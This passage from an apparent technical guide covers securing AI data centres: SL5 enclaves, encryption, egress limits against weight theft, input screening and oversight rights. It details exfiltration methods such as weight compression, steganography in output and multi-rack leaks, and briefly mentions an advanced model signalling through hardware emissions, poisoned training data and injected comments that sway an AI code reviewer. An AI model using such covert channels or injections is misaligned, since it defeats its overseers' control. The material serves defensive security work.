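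Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that NVIDIA's GPUs run only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. But an old version with a known flaw may still carry a valid signature, so the operator has to check the version too.

Tenants who get only virtual machines usually can't rewrite the motherboard's firmware, so the operator can check it less often and clean mainly the memory and disks between tenants. If a virtual machine directly controls a GPU, the operator needs to check that GPU's firmware and settings after every tenant. While a tenant is renting a whole server, the operator should also block the connection between the server's operating system and its management controller, because an administrator on the server can often use it to create accounts on the controller.

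## Building a physically separate enclave

Virtual machines, network rules and confidential computing depend on equipment that both sides of a boundary share. Attackers at SL5, the highest of the five security levels that RAND (2024) defined, may be able to defeat any of it. An operator who expects such attackers has to put the most sensitive assets in an enclave, a physically separate partition with its own machines, rooms and access rules.

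### Sibling supercomputers at Livermore

The simplest way to get physical separation is to buy two machines. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which works on US nuclear weapons, runs classified simulations on a supercomputer called El Capitan. It also has a smaller machine, Tuolumne, which has about a tenth of El Capitan's computing power and is "completely dedicated to unclassified computing", according to the laboratory's *Description of Facilities and Resources*. Axios' *Up close with the world's largest supercomputer* (2025) reports that the two machines are similar in design and stand in the same large data centre.

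That document lists 43,808 accelerators in El Capitan, while Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Reference Systems* lists 44,544. By either count, whole-machine separation is practical at the scale of a large AI cluster.

El Capitan's first users reached it over an unclassified network in 2024, while the manufacturer was still completing the system (LeGendre and Bertsch, 2025, *El Capitan Readiness L2 Summary*). Livermore accepted the machine that October and moved it into the classified environment in March 2025. Installing a machine outside the classified environment first probably makes the work easier, because outside engineers can work on it before it holds any secrets. It also gives an attacker several months to plant malicious firmware, so a builder who does this should check all the firmware when moving the machine.

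Livermore has one advantage that an AI company lacks, which is that the US government can vet its staff for security clearances.

### The SL5 network and its weight enclaves

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out a design for AI companies in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from AI laboratories, government and data-centre operators. The Foundation for American Innovation had found that the most widely used security standards were not designed for AI training. To address this gap, the task force adapts NIST's general catalogue of security controls. NIST (2026) put the result on the agenda of its July workshop, but that does not mean NIST has adopted it.

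The document is a draft, version 0.1, and covers only measures that take years to prepare. Its assumed attacker has the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The main intended user is a company whose models can almost do AI research on their own. Thiergart and colleagues expect such models to be worth more for internal research than for sale, so their design has no connection for customers.

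The design has two layers. The outer layer, the SL5 network, is air-gapped and can span several sites, including offices. Researchers use it for code, experiments and less sensitive models. The inner layer consists of weight enclaves, which hold the most sensitive models and every system that reads their weights, including those for training, inference and interpretability research.

An enclave runs only approved software, so a change to the code has to go through several steps:

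1. A researcher writes the code in the SL5 network, outside the enclave, and can try it on a less sensitive model.
2. The company tests the code to a standard that reflects the attackers it expects.
3. Authorised staff sign the approved version with a cryptographic key.
4. The signed code enters the enclave, where each accelerator checks the signature before running it.

Nobody may write or edit code interactively inside the enclave, so a researcher who finds a bug has to repeat all four steps. If the steps take two hours, the researcher can try at most four fixes in a working day.

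The rules are looser outside the enclaves. When a protected model designs an experiment, it stays in its enclave and the experiment runs on a confined machine in the SL5 network. Hardware at the enclave's boundary limits how much data can leave. This protects the weights as long as they are much larger than the outputs researchers need.

Data from outside first enters a physically separate staging area. Automated tools screen it for attacks on AI systems, such as training examples that plant a hidden behaviour in a model, and people review suspicious items. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available tools are inadequate against sophisticated attackers. An attack hidden in training data could therefore pass screening and cross the air gap.

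Suppose the hypothetical laboratory from the earlier sections raised the security of its unreleased model from SL4 to SL5. Its training and evaluation partitions would become weight enclaves, since both hold the unreleased weights. The agent sandbox would move into the SL5 network, while the customer inference servers, which connect to the internet, would stay outside. The agents currently use a model on those servers, so they would need another copy of it inside the air gap.

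The evaluator's encrypted test questions would cause a new problem because the standard requires screening all outside data that models will read. The two sides would need to review a screening program and run it where neither can see the questions or change the result.

### Rooms, shielding and staff

Thiergart and colleagues place any system with a network path to protected information in a Red Zone. Equipment with no such path can stay in a Black Zone, even in the same building. Red Zones follow an adapted version of the rules for rooms where US agencies handle secret intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous enclosure, normally without windows, and staff enter through pairs of interlocking doors that stop anyone from following them in. The rules forbid wireless devices, cameras and microphones, so all equipment uses cables.

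Electronic equipment also gives off faint signals that can reveal what it is processing. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists these leaks among the ways to attack a model. Red Zones therefore need both radio shielding and power equipment that keeps signals from escaping along the supply lines.

Racks in weight enclaves also need their own shielding. The specification requires 100 decibels of attenuation from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz, so only one ten-billionth of a signal's power gets through. One reason for this second layer is that an advanced model might deliberately vary its hardware's emissions to send messages. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled whether racks need the full specification or a weaker one. They also leave open whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building, which greatly affects the cost.

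The staff rules have five tiers, rising from ordinary background screening at the bottom to interviews, close monitoring and limits on later employment at the top. The top tier is for custodians of the weights, whom the company rescreens every 13 months. Sensitive operations on the weights need approval from two people, at least one of them a custodian, and the company can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key between the two.

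Only people in the top tier may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorised people must be there at all times. Every terminal on the SL5 network also has to be in a Red Zone. Taken literally, these rules mean a company with 300 researchers on the network must put all of them through its strictest vetting or escort them all day, including those who never work with the weights. A builder should settle this early, because it affects recruitment as much as construction.

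Private vetting may be inadequate even for the top tier. A company can ask applicants to fill in a form modelled on the government's, but it can check the answers only against sources it can lawfully use. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that companies may need classified contracts, information from the government or new laws to vet people better.

### Encryption between sites

The SL5 network can connect several sites if every link between them passes through at least two encryptors in series, made by different companies. An encryptor scrambles all traffic on a line, and an identical device at the other end restores it. Data leaving site A goes through one company's device and then the other's, and site B removes the two layers in reverse order. An attacker who finds a flaw in one product must still get past the other layer.

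If an attacker has a 10 percent chance of finding a usable flaw in each product, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance of getting through both is 1 percent. But two manufacturers may use the same encryption chip or software library, and then one flaw could let an attacker through both layers. Thiergart and colleagues require different manufacturers, which does not rule out shared components. A buyer should therefore ask which chips and software each device uses, and use separate keys for the two layers.

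The encryptors must meet at least Level 3 of the four levels in FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for encryption equipment. Government contractors can get devices that the National Security Agency has certified to a higher standard. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether the ordinary commercial level protects well enough against the attackers they assume.

More devices also mean more interruptions. A link with two encryptors at each end depends on four devices. It should stop when any of them fails, because continuing would send data with less protection. If each device works 99.9 percent of the time, the link is down for about 35 hours a year. Spare encryptors would reduce this, but the draft does not yet specify how to arrange them safely.

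Cables that carry a weight enclave's traffic out of a Red Zone, for example to a neighbouring building, also need a hardened conduit with alarms. The usual government rules require this only for unencrypted traffic, but the SL5 design requires it for encrypted traffic as well.

### What current accelerators lack

Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker may control the server around an accelerator. In their design, data reaches the accelerator encrypted. The accelerator blocks the server's access to its memory before decrypting the data, and restores access only after encrypting the results. Accelerators also verify one another's identity without relying on the server, and encrypt everything they exchange over NVLink or similar links. Someone who takes over the server or taps a cable would get only unreadable data.

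Current hardware meets some of these requirements. NVIDIA's Blackwell generation is the draft's main example:

| Requirement for the accelerator | Current position |
|---|---|
| Encrypted links to other accelerators | Benchmark tests mentioned in the previous section report this for Blackwell |
| Control over the server's access to its memory | Blackwell depends on the processor's protected area |
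| Checks that all code has a valid signature | Blackwell accepts only signed firmware, but depends on the processor's protected area to verify other code |
| Resistance to physical attacks on the chip and its memory | Outside the commercial threat models |
| Protection against harmful combinations of approved operations | Missing |

Blackwell's dependence on the processor is a serious weakness at this level, because processors are vulnerable to the TEE.fail attack. An enclave's locked rooms make that attack harder, but a staff member could still carry it out.

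The last row concerns what Thiergart and colleagues call composition attacks. One approved operation might copy part of the weights into a temporary area, and another might write that area to a results file. Each is harmless alone, but an attacker who controls the server could run them in sequence to extract the weights. One remedy is firmware that accepts operations only in an approved order, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design. The other is to combine many small operations into a few large ones and verify that they can't leak data, alone or together. The second remedy doesn't need the chipmaker's help, but it makes the company's own software harder to write.

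NVIDIA's newer Rubin generation has rack-wide confidential computing, which may close some of the gaps. The encryption has to keep up with faster links, which VentureBeat puts at 3.6 terabytes per second for each GPU, double Blackwell's figure. Faster encryption would not remove the dependence on the processor, so buyers should ask about that dependence separately.

Chipmakers have to include these features in a design before manufacturing starts, so AI companies need to request them years ahead. TIME's *Exclusive Report* (2025) cites data-centre security researchers who said that dozens of sites might also be impossible to upgrade to the necessary level. The task force wants companies to prepare now so that, by 2028 or 2029, they can switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. A finished machine can change environments, as El Capitan did, but Livermore had planned for that from the start.

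### RAND's secure inference data centre

A builder who gives up training and frequent software changes may be able to start sooner. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes an SL5 facility that only runs finished models. It strictly partitions the building's systems and uses data diodes, which physically let data pass in only one direction. The protocols for exchanges between partitions are formally verified, meaning that a mathematical proof shows the design follows stated rules in every case the proof covers. Such a proof does not cover rules the designers forgot to state or devices that someone has tampered with.

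This kind of proof is more realistic if the software doesn't change, because every change could require a new proof. RAND also wants each part of the facility to have as few features as possible, from the overall concept down to the circuits.

*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, March 2026) presents similar choices. Comer, who works at RAND, and Young listed the steps in a data centre's work, removed every step and feature that was not essential, and then set rules for the remaining parts. The resulting facility has custom equipment, fixed software, no networking and few people on site, and its users have to accept delays and interruptions. They concluded that adding security controls to a general-purpose data centre has limited potential.

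The two SL5 designs suit different users:

| | SL5 standard | RAND's inference data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Training models and using them for research inside the company | Running finished models |
| Software | Changes after testing and signing, with looser rules outside the enclaves | Fixed |
| Connections | An air-gapped network that can join several sites | Limited, with one-way links between partitions |
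| Intended users | Companies close to automating AI research | National security, emergency response and pilot projects |
| Readiness | Aims for 2028 or 2029 and needs features that current accelerators lack | RAND says that builders can start now |

In 2024 RAND said some of the measures needed against the most capable states were not yet feasible. It now says its proposed inference data centres "can be implemented today using proven technologies". The two statements are compatible if limiting a facility to inference removes the hardest requirements. A facility that never trains a model doesn't need to let researchers change its software, and fixed software gives an attacker fewer operations to combine.

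But RAND also recommends starting work on detailed designs and prototypes, so the claim is based on proven components, not on a finished facility that someone has tried to break into. The design also doesn't protect copies of the weights stored elsewhere, such as on the servers that trained the model.

### Training across several sites

Each weight enclave must be in a single facility and may not have a direct network link to another enclave. Small transfers can go through the SL5 network, but anything above the enclave's outbound limit has to travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make training across several sites infeasible.

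The conflict comes from the size of the gradients the sites must exchange. For the one-terabyte model in the earlier examples, each site would send roughly a terabyte at every training step. A link fast enough for that could also transmit the whole model to a thief in the time one step takes, so a limit low enough to prevent theft would also stop the training. At RAND's SL5 limit of 50 gigabytes a month, sending a single gradient would take 20 months.

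Disks can carry enough data between sites, but they are slow to arrive. A daily delivery of 100 terabytes averages more than a gigabyte per second, which is far more than a limited link would allow. But if a training step takes 20 seconds, each site completes 4,320 steps between deliveries. The sites' copies of the model diverge in that time, and averaging them once a day may give a worse model than synchronising at every step.

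Thiergart and colleagues suggest reinforcement learning with daily exchanges, but call the idea speculative. It may suit slow deliveries better than other training because much of the work is generating attempts at tasks, which doesn't require exchanging gradients. But the sites would learn partly from attempts by out-of-date versions of the model. Two sites that exchange disks every day would also make 180 deliveries in 90 days, and staff would have to guard each one and keep the keys separate from the disks.

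A network link between enclaves would avoid the delay, but its encryption would have to be trustworthy. One of the draft's main open questions is whether any long-distance link can withstand attacks by the most capable states. Even if one can, the encryptors on a fast link would be the only protection for everything that crosses it, including enough data to reconstruct the model.

The practical alternative is to build one site that is large enough for the biggest training job. The hypothetical laboratory has all 4,096 accelerators in one building, so the rule would not constrain it until it outgrew that building. A company that already trains across several sites would have to accept smaller jobs or find enough power and land in one place.

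### Whether laboratories would accept such isolation

Some critics with experience in high-security work think AI laboratories will never accept these conditions. They consider the isolation alone enough to rule the design out, and think the demands on suppliers make adoption even less likely. They expect companies to adopt something much weaker and call it equivalent. Some also doubt that the full set of measures would stop a state that made stealing a model a top priority.

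The SL5 Task Force's own account, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, gives the critics some support. The task force acknowledges that current best practice at AI companies falls short of SL5, and expects that on the present course automated AI research will probably arrive before SL5 does. Security executives from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the standard, but Thiergart and colleagues caution that contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it.

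Companies also have an easier option. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 controls against organised criminals and insiders, and RAND expects that a company can put them in place within six to 12 months. A company under competitive pressure may reasonably start with these controls, but it should not expect to reach SL5 later by adding more to the same building.

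The objection is strongest against moving all of a laboratory's research into an enclave. A small enclave for one model would interrupt far fewer people, and the laboratory would learn from it how long code approval takes and which tasks staff try to do elsewhere. Livermore's users accept a similar division, although their work was already classified before the machine arrived.

The critics' warning about weak substitutes is harder to answer, because the draft lets a company's own security chief or site security manager certify its Red Zones. Thiergart and colleagues themselves question whether this gives the same assurance as government accreditation. A customer or regulator told that an enclave meets SL5 should therefore ask who certified it and which requirements the company left out.

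## Controlling what crosses a partition boundary

Any partition that does useful work, including a weight enclave, has to take in code and data and send out results. Every path that carries them can also carry an attack in or a secret out. Builders therefore keep the number of paths small and put devices on each one to limit what can pass.

### Crossing devices and what gets past them

| Crossing | What it checks | What it cannot stop |
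|---|---|---|
| Firewall | Addresses and port numbers, against a list of permitted connections | Stolen data or an attack sent over a permitted connection |
| Application gateway | Who is asking, and whether each request has the right form and size | A well-formed request that exploits the software behind the gateway |
| Guard | The content of each file or message, against written rules for release | Data hidden in content that satisfies the rules |
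| Data diode | Nothing, but data can pass in only one direction | Anything harmful that travels in that direction |
| Physical media | Whatever staff check, such as the carrier, the label and the files | A disloyal carrier, or a malicious file that the scan misses |

An application gateway ends the user's connection and opens a separate one to the inside, so the two sides never exchange packets directly. A guard can go further and rebuild what it passes on. If researchers need training statistics, for example, the guard might accept only tables with fixed columns, round the numbers and write them to a new file. This discards anything hidden in the old file's formatting, but someone could still hide a little data in the rounded numbers. Strong guards are also hard to buy. NIST's general catalogue of controls, in a passage Thiergart and colleagues reproduce, warns that off-the-shelf products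 generally lack the more advanced filtering.

A data diode is usually an optical fibre with only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. No stolen password or software flaw can reverse it, because the receiving end has no transmitter. A diode that points into a partition protects the partition's secrets but not against sabotage, while one that points out protects against sabotage but lets secrets leave.

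Disks are easy to overlook because they are not part of the network. In the hypothetical laboratory, outgoing traffic from the training partition is capped at 1 megabit per second, so the finished one-terabyte model would take about three months to reach the customer servers. Staff would carry it over on an encrypted disk instead. Because a disk can move more data in a minute than the capped connection can in a month, the laboratory needs to count every disk, have two people handle each one and send the encryption key separately.

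### An inference service with two one-way paths

RAND's proposed SL5 inference data centre relies on data diodes, but a question and its answer have to travel in opposite directions. A service of this kind therefore needs one diode in and another out. In a simple version, a request would go like this:

1. The user sends a question to an outer gateway. The gateway checks the user's identity, gives the question a number and records who sent it.
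2. The gateway sends the question through the inbound diode. No acknowledgement can come back, so the gateway adds spare data from which the receiver can repair small errors, and it sends no faster than the receiver can accept.
3. An inner server checks the message's format and passes the question to the model.
4. A guard checks the form of the model's answer, counts its bytes against the egress limit and sends it through the outbound diode with the question's number.
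5. The outer gateway matches the number to the user and delivers the answer. If nothing arrives within a set time, it sends the question again.

Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* describes a similar exchange between an inner and an outer data centre. Only the answer and its number have to leave the inner data centre, because the outer one already has the question. This greatly reduces outgoing traffic if, as seems likely, models take in more text than they produce.

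An attacker who can send questions through one data diode and read answers through another has a narrow two-way connection, so two diodes do not create an air gap. A malicious question could exploit a flaw in the inner server, and the answers could then carry out pieces of the weights. The advantage of two diodes is that all outgoing data passes one point, where a simple device can count it. On an ordinary connection, every inbound transfer also sends acknowledgements back out, and an attacker can hide data in those too.

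Srinivasan and Vasu (2026), in *Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing*, remove the return path. Their terminal runs the model locally, receives data only by one-way broadcast or through a diode, and verifies each packet's signature before processing it. The weights therefore cannot leave over the network, but only someone at the terminal can use the model. They defend the design with a formal argument about a defined set of attackers, and they have applied for a patent on parts of it.

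### How long it takes to remove the weights

Most secrets are small enough to leave through almost any connection. Model weights are unusual because they are so large, and an egress limit takes advantage of this. The basic calculation is:

time to remove the weights = size ÷ permitted rate

A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Copying it across the boundary takes 80 seconds at 100 gigabits per second, an ordinary speed for a data-centre link. It takes about 9 days at 10 megabits per second and about 93 days at 1 megabit per second.

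A long delay helps mainly because someone may notice the theft before it is complete. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) models this as a fixed chance of detection each day. If that chance is 1 percent, a thief who needs 93 days escapes notice 39 percent of the time, while one who needs 9 days does so 91 percent of the time. An egress limit without monitoring therefore protects much less, unless it is so low that the model would be obsolete before the thief had all of it.

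The same limit does little to protect small secrets. A megabyte of research code takes 8 seconds to copy out at 1 megabit per second, and RAND warns that stealing research insights could save a rival years of work. An egress limit also doesn't stop an intruder from running the model where it is.

### The conflict with normal use

The limit has to leave room for the model's legitimate output. Suppose a rack of 72 accelerators serves this model, and each accelerator produces 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per second. At 2 bytes per token, the rack sends out 1.44 megabytes per second, or about 11.5 megabits, which exceeds a limit of 10 megabits per second. An intruder who could use all of this traffic could send out 1 terabyte in about 8 days.

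A popular service needs many racks. Together, one hundred racks would send 144 megabytes per second, enough to copy the whole model out in about 2 hours.

The combined outbound rate of all the racks matters because every rack that serves the model can hold or reach the same weights. An intruder who controls all 100 racks can send a different hundredth of the file from each and reassemble it elsewhere. Even if each rack is limited to 1 megabit per second, together they could send out the whole model in about 22 hours. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) gives the more extreme example of 10,000 servers that each leak one ten-thousandth of the weights, which would happen too fast for people to intervene.

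The operator therefore has to set one limit for all copies of a model and divide it among the places that hold them. In the hypothetical laboratory, the training and evaluation partitions both hold the unreleased weights. If each partition may send 1 megabit per second, the full weights could leak in 46 days instead of 93.

The device that enforces the limit also has to be out of the intruder's reach. Redwood Research suggests cables that physically can't carry data faster than a set rate, plus several independent counters that each read a split-off copy of the light in the fibre. The counters must count message numbers, headers and retransmissions. An intruder can also hide data in the timing of messages, but this is slow. At 100 messages a second, with one bit hidden in the timing of each, sending a terabyte would take about 2,500 years.

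### Compression, smaller models and output checks

Both sides can compress. The thief can shrink the weights, and the operator can shrink the legitimate output and so lower the limit.

Ordinary compression has to keep a model fast enough to use, but a thief can compress it further, accept a damaged copy, and repair it later with more training. Brown and colleagues compressed a model with 1.5 billion weights about 14-fold, from 16 bits per weight to 1.15. After retraining on 1 billion tokens, it scored 54.9 percent on a general knowledge test, compared with 56.5 for the original. A model with 7 billion weights lost more accuracy, scoring 65.5 percent instead of 70.5 even at 3 bits per weight, although they retrained it much less. They suggest that larger models may allow compression of 100-fold or more, but they based that estimate on how closely the restored weights match the originals and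 did not fully test how well such a model performs.

Operators should still plan for a thief who can compress the weights to about 1 bit each. That would shrink the trillion-weight model, which uses 8 bits per weight, to 125 gigabytes. Sending the compressed copy out at 1 megabit per second would take 12 days. Under RAND's SL5 limit of 50 gigabytes a month, it would take two and a half months, compared with 20 months for the uncompressed model.

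Smaller models are harder to protect for the same reason. A model with 100 billion weights is a tenth the size of one with a trillion, and operators often use smaller models to serve more people, so they have to permit more traffic.

An operator can compress text heavily by keeping a copy of the same small language model on both sides of the boundary. The model predicts each next token, and the inner side sends only the corrections. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) used this method to losslessly compress real chatbot conversations to about 9 percent of their original size, after adapting the small model to each topic. Both sides must compute exactly the same predictions, because small numerical differences between chips can make the rest of a message unreadable.

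A more radical method in the same paper keeps the strong model's text inside the boundary. A small model outside writes an answer and asks ten yes-or-no questions about it, and the strong model sends back ten bits. Depending on the test, this corrected between 7 and 72 percent of the small model's wrong answers to mathematics, science and coding problems that a stronger model could solve. But the strong model was given the correct answers before it replied, and on the easier tests the small model did nearly as well when it answered its own questions. The method is untested on open-ended work such as writing or advice, so an operator can't yet rely on it for a general service.

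Output checks limit how much of the permitted traffic a thief can use. Simple filters look for long strings of numbers or improbable text, but a thief can evade them by hiding data in the choice between equally natural words. Brown and colleagues estimate that up to a tenth of ordinary text could carry hidden data this way.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues propose a stronger check. A language model picks each token using random numbers, which can be reproduced from a fixed starting value called the seed. A separate, isolated server runs the same model with the same seed and compares the tokens. Unaltered answers match almost everywhere, apart from small numerical differences between chips, so a thief can alter very little without being noticed. On an open model with 30 billion weights, the check left less than 0.5 percent of the traffic usable for theft. The checking server must be free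 of the intruder and needs its own protected copy of the weights.

The effects are easiest to compare in the example above:

| Situation | Time to remove the model through one rack | Through 100 racks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain output, full weights (1 TB) | 8 days | 2 hours |
| Output compressed to 9 percent, full weights | 89 days | 21 hours |
| Output compressed to 9 percent, weights compressed to 125 GB | 11 days | 3 hours |
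| Output checked so that 0.5 percent is usable, full weights | 4.4 years | 16 days |
| Output checked so that 0.5 percent is usable, weights compressed to 125 GB | 201 days | 2 days |

Output checks help more than output compression in this example, but neither gives a large public service a long delay against a thief who compresses the weights. The operator can't multiply the two reductions to get their combined effect, because good output compression removes some of the same room for hidden data as the checks do.

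*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes placing a gateway device at the edge of the cluster to capture traffic for later verification and to alter outgoing data, removing places where a sender could hide information. The design is schematic, so how well it would work in practice is unknown.

Images, speech and video make the problem much worse. Brown and colleagues estimate that one 1.5-megabyte image contains as much data as 50 days of an average user's text. They suggest separating the servers that hold the language model from those that produce images or sound. Only text then has to leave the language model's servers, so the limit on their outgoing data can stay low.

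### Whether such limits are practical

Redwood Research's case for egress limits depends on how much a model writes over its lifetime. Developers who get the most capability from a fixed training budget use roughly 20 training tokens per weight. Redwood argues that if users generated vastly more tokens than that, the developer would have done better to spend more on training. At 20 output tokens per weight, a trillion-weight model would generate 20 trillion tokens, or 40 terabytes, which is 40 times the size of its weights. Compressing the output to 9 percent of its original size reduces it to 3.6 times the size of the weights, and Redwood's most optimistic figure of 0.1 bits per token reduces it to a quarter of their size.

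But the 100 racks in the example would produce 20 trillion tokens in just over three days, so the argument is much more convincing for a model that a company keeps for internal research than for one it sells to the public. The proposal's author, who says he is not a security expert, put the chance of a cheap and nearly complete defence at about 25 percent. He gave about 60 percent to the weaker claim that compressing and limiting output would be a useful line of defence.

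The SL5 standard's control on preventing exfiltration (the unauthorised removal of data) requires hardware that caps the rate at which data can leave each weight enclave, so the cap holds even if nobody detects the theft. Companies must also test whether data can get out, at intervals they choose. Thiergart and colleagues require other controls if the outputs that need to leave are not much smaller than the weights.

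They suggest several ways to keep the outputs small:

- Put systems that need a lot of the model's output inside the enclave.
- Remove the model's intermediate reasoning from answers before they leave.
- Combine results inside the enclave and send out only the summary.
- Let the protected model send out a short plan for an experiment, which a less capable model outside turns into code.

The draft sets no number for the cap. Thiergart and colleagues list the right thresholds as an open question, to be worked out from the model's size and the expected attackers. Given the results on compression, a builder should use the model's compressed size.

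Anthropic has applied the same idea to a commercial service. When it activated its ASL-3 safeguards (the third of its AI Safety Levels) for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced preliminary controls on outgoing bandwidth from the systems that hold the model's weights. The controls were meant to block suspicious traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggested a theft. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time, but the announcement gave no rate. An April 2026 paper by Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, cited the company's 2025 account in discussing egress limits but gave no figures for its present controls. A customer or regulator who wants to rely on these controls should ask for the total limit across all copies of the weights and the results of any attempt to get data past it.

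### Screening what comes in

Incoming data can do harm even if nothing leaves the partition. The SL5 standard treats poisoned training data, and documents with instructions that hijack a model, as malicious code. It requires screening everything a model might read, including images, sound, configuration files and code. Code needs particular care if an AI system reviews it, because an attacker can write comments that persuade the system to approve it.

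Staff can review all the data that the automated tools quarantine or only a sample, but reviewing all of it takes many people when volumes are large. If 2 million documents arrive each day and the tools wrongly flag 0.1 percent, staff would have 2,000 harmless documents to review. At three minutes each, this would take 100 hours, a full day's work for more than 12 people. Tools that flag less would require fewer reviewers but let more attacks through.

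Companies also need to record which version of the tools screened each file. When better tools become available, staff can rescan old data and find attacks that are already inside the partition, though a model trained on that data in the meantime may have to be retrained.

Some services can't wait for human review, such as the systems Guo and Tomlinson describe that fetch company documents or records from live databases while answering a question. Screening for these services has to take a fraction of a second, so it will miss more than human review would. An operator can limit the damage by keeping such systems away from the most sensitive weights and restricting the actions the model can take on what it reads.

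A valid signature on a program shows that the key holder approved it and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the program is safe. If an attacker adds a hidden function before the supplier signs an update, every later signature check will accept it. The company should therefore test the update itself and then add its own signature, which the machines inside the partition require.

### Urgent patches

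These checks delay repairs as well as attacks. If a supplier publishes a fix for a serious flaw, the operator might need 2 hours to verify and screen it, 24 to test it on spare servers, 2 for two people to approve and sign it, and 12 to install it in stages. The partition would then remain vulnerable for 40 hours after the fix is public, and an attacker could use that time to find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions.

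How urgently a flaw needs patching depends on where it is. A flaw that an attacker can exploit only by running code inside the partition is less urgent, because unsigned code shouldn't be able to run there. A flaw in a gateway or guard is much more dangerous, because outsiders can reach those devices directly. The operator should patch gateways and guards first, and close the crossing while testing the patch if the service can tolerate the interruption. A second gateway from a different manufacturer would let the crossing stay open.

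A company should agree on an emergency procedure before it needs one. The procedure can allow shorter testing and installation on a few servers first, with the old version ready in case the patch fails. It should keep the signature checks and the two approvals, which take little time. Without them, an attacker could get a malicious update installed just by making it look urgent. With testing and installation cut to 4 hours each, the same patch would be in place after 12 hours instead of 40.

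## Giving each partition its own oversight

An emergency patch that needs two approvals is safe only if no single person can give both. If one administrator can reset both approvers' passwords, he can approve the patch alone. Similarly, a partition's own overseer has little authority if someone else controls the systems that carry out her decisions.

### Six rights to check

Anyone assessing a partition can ask six questions about it. Each answer should list by name everyone who could exercise the right, including people whose job descriptions don't mention it.

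1. **Who can administer the machines?** The list includes anyone who can reach the management controllers or change accounts in the identity system, the software that checks logins.
2. **Who holds the encryption keys?** A person who can edit the rules of the key management system holds the keys in practice, even if he has never seen one.
3. **Who approves software?** Whoever signs updates can change what the machines do, so outside suppliers belong on this list.
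4. **Who reads the logs, and who can delete them?** The overseer needs a copy that the partition's administrators can't alter, for example one that arrives through a data diode.
5. **Who can stop the partition?** The overseer's method has to work without help from the people she oversees. A command to the scheduler fails if they run the scheduler. Withdrawing a decryption key prevents new jobs from loading the weights, but a job that has already loaded them continues. Cutting the power works on both.
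6. **Who can move the boundary?** This covers adding servers, opening a connection to another partition and merging the two.

Two partitions have separate governance if nobody can exercise these rights in both, except rights that both sides have deliberately given to a common overseer.

### How one shared administrator defeats the checklist

Suppose the hypothetical laboratory gives each partition its own administrators, key custodians and log readers. All of them log in through one company-wide identity system, and one engineer administers it. If he wants the unreleased weights, he can proceed like this:

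1. He issues himself new credentials for two of the custodians who must jointly approve any copy.
2. He requests the copy from one account and approves it from the other. The key management system receives two valid approvals and releases the key.
3. He makes the copy with a training administrator's account, then deletes the entries with an account that controls the logs.

Every right had a separate holder on paper. An intruder who steals this engineer's login gets the same powers.

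Suppose any two of five custodians can release the weights, and each has an independent 1 percent chance per year of taking a bribe or losing control of their account. The chance that at least two do so in the same year is about 0.1 percent, compared with 4.9 percent if any one of them could act alone. If an identity administrator with the same 1 percent chance can also release the weights alone through the shared account, the total rises to 1.1 percent, and he accounts for most of it.

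The laboratory can fix this by giving each custodian a hardware token in person. The token signs approvals with a key that never leaves it, and changing the list of accepted tokens also requires two custodians. The identity administrator can then lock custodians out but can't impersonate them. A separate identity system for each partition is better still, and it keeps an outage in one from spreading to the others.

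### Rights in the hypothetical laboratory

The laboratory's original plan put the security team in charge of every management network, with separate credentials for each. If the same engineers hold all those credentials, the team is itself a shared super-administrator. A safer plan assigns different engineers to each partition and leaves the security team with rights to review, read and stop:

| Right | Training | Customer inference | Agent sandbox | Evaluation |
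|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administer machines | Training engineers | Product engineers | Research engineers | The laboratory's evaluation engineers, with the evaluator's staff present for physical work |
| Hold keys | Any two of five custodians | Two of a different group for the weights, customers for their own data | Research team | Two training custodians for the weights, the evaluator for her questions |
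| Approve software | A training engineer and a security reviewer | A product engineer and a security reviewer | A research engineer and a security reviewer for the sandbox itself, nobody for agents' code | The laboratory and the evaluator |
| Read logs | Head of training, security team | Product team, security team, each customer for its own data | Research team, security team | Both sides, but only the evaluator sees the questions |
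| Stop | Head of training or security team | Head of product or security team | Any researcher or the security team | Either side |
| Restart | Two people, one of whom did not order the stop | As for training | As for training | Both sides |
| Move the boundary | Heads of both affected partitions and head of security | As for training | As for training | As for training, plus the evaluator |
| Use emergency access | Two of five people on call | As for training | As for training | One person from each side |

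Rights that only let someone block actions are much safer to share than rights to take them. Someone who steals a security reviewer's login can halt all four partitions, which would be expensive, but can't use that login alone to copy the weights or install software. For the same reason, one person can stop a partition, but restarting it requires two. Stopping training by mistake usually loses the work since the last checkpoint, whereas a delay in stopping a theft could let the thief take the whole model.

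The evaluator can stop her own tests, but that doesn't prevent the laboratory from releasing the model. If the laboratory wants her verdict to be binding, it can set the key management system for the customer servers to decrypt a new model only with her signature. This protects against a hurried product team, but a determined laboratory could still rebuild the system without that rule, because it owns the servers.

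Approval for boundary changes must take earlier changes into account. Suppose the laboratory waives approval for moves of fewer than eight servers. A manager could then move seven a week, or 91 in a quarter, without approval. A limit on the total moved since the last full approval prevents this.

Emergency access is for failures that the normal administrators can't repair in time. One workable procedure for the training partition is:

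1. The laboratory splits the emergency password mathematically into five shares, any two of which reconstruct it, and gives them to five people.
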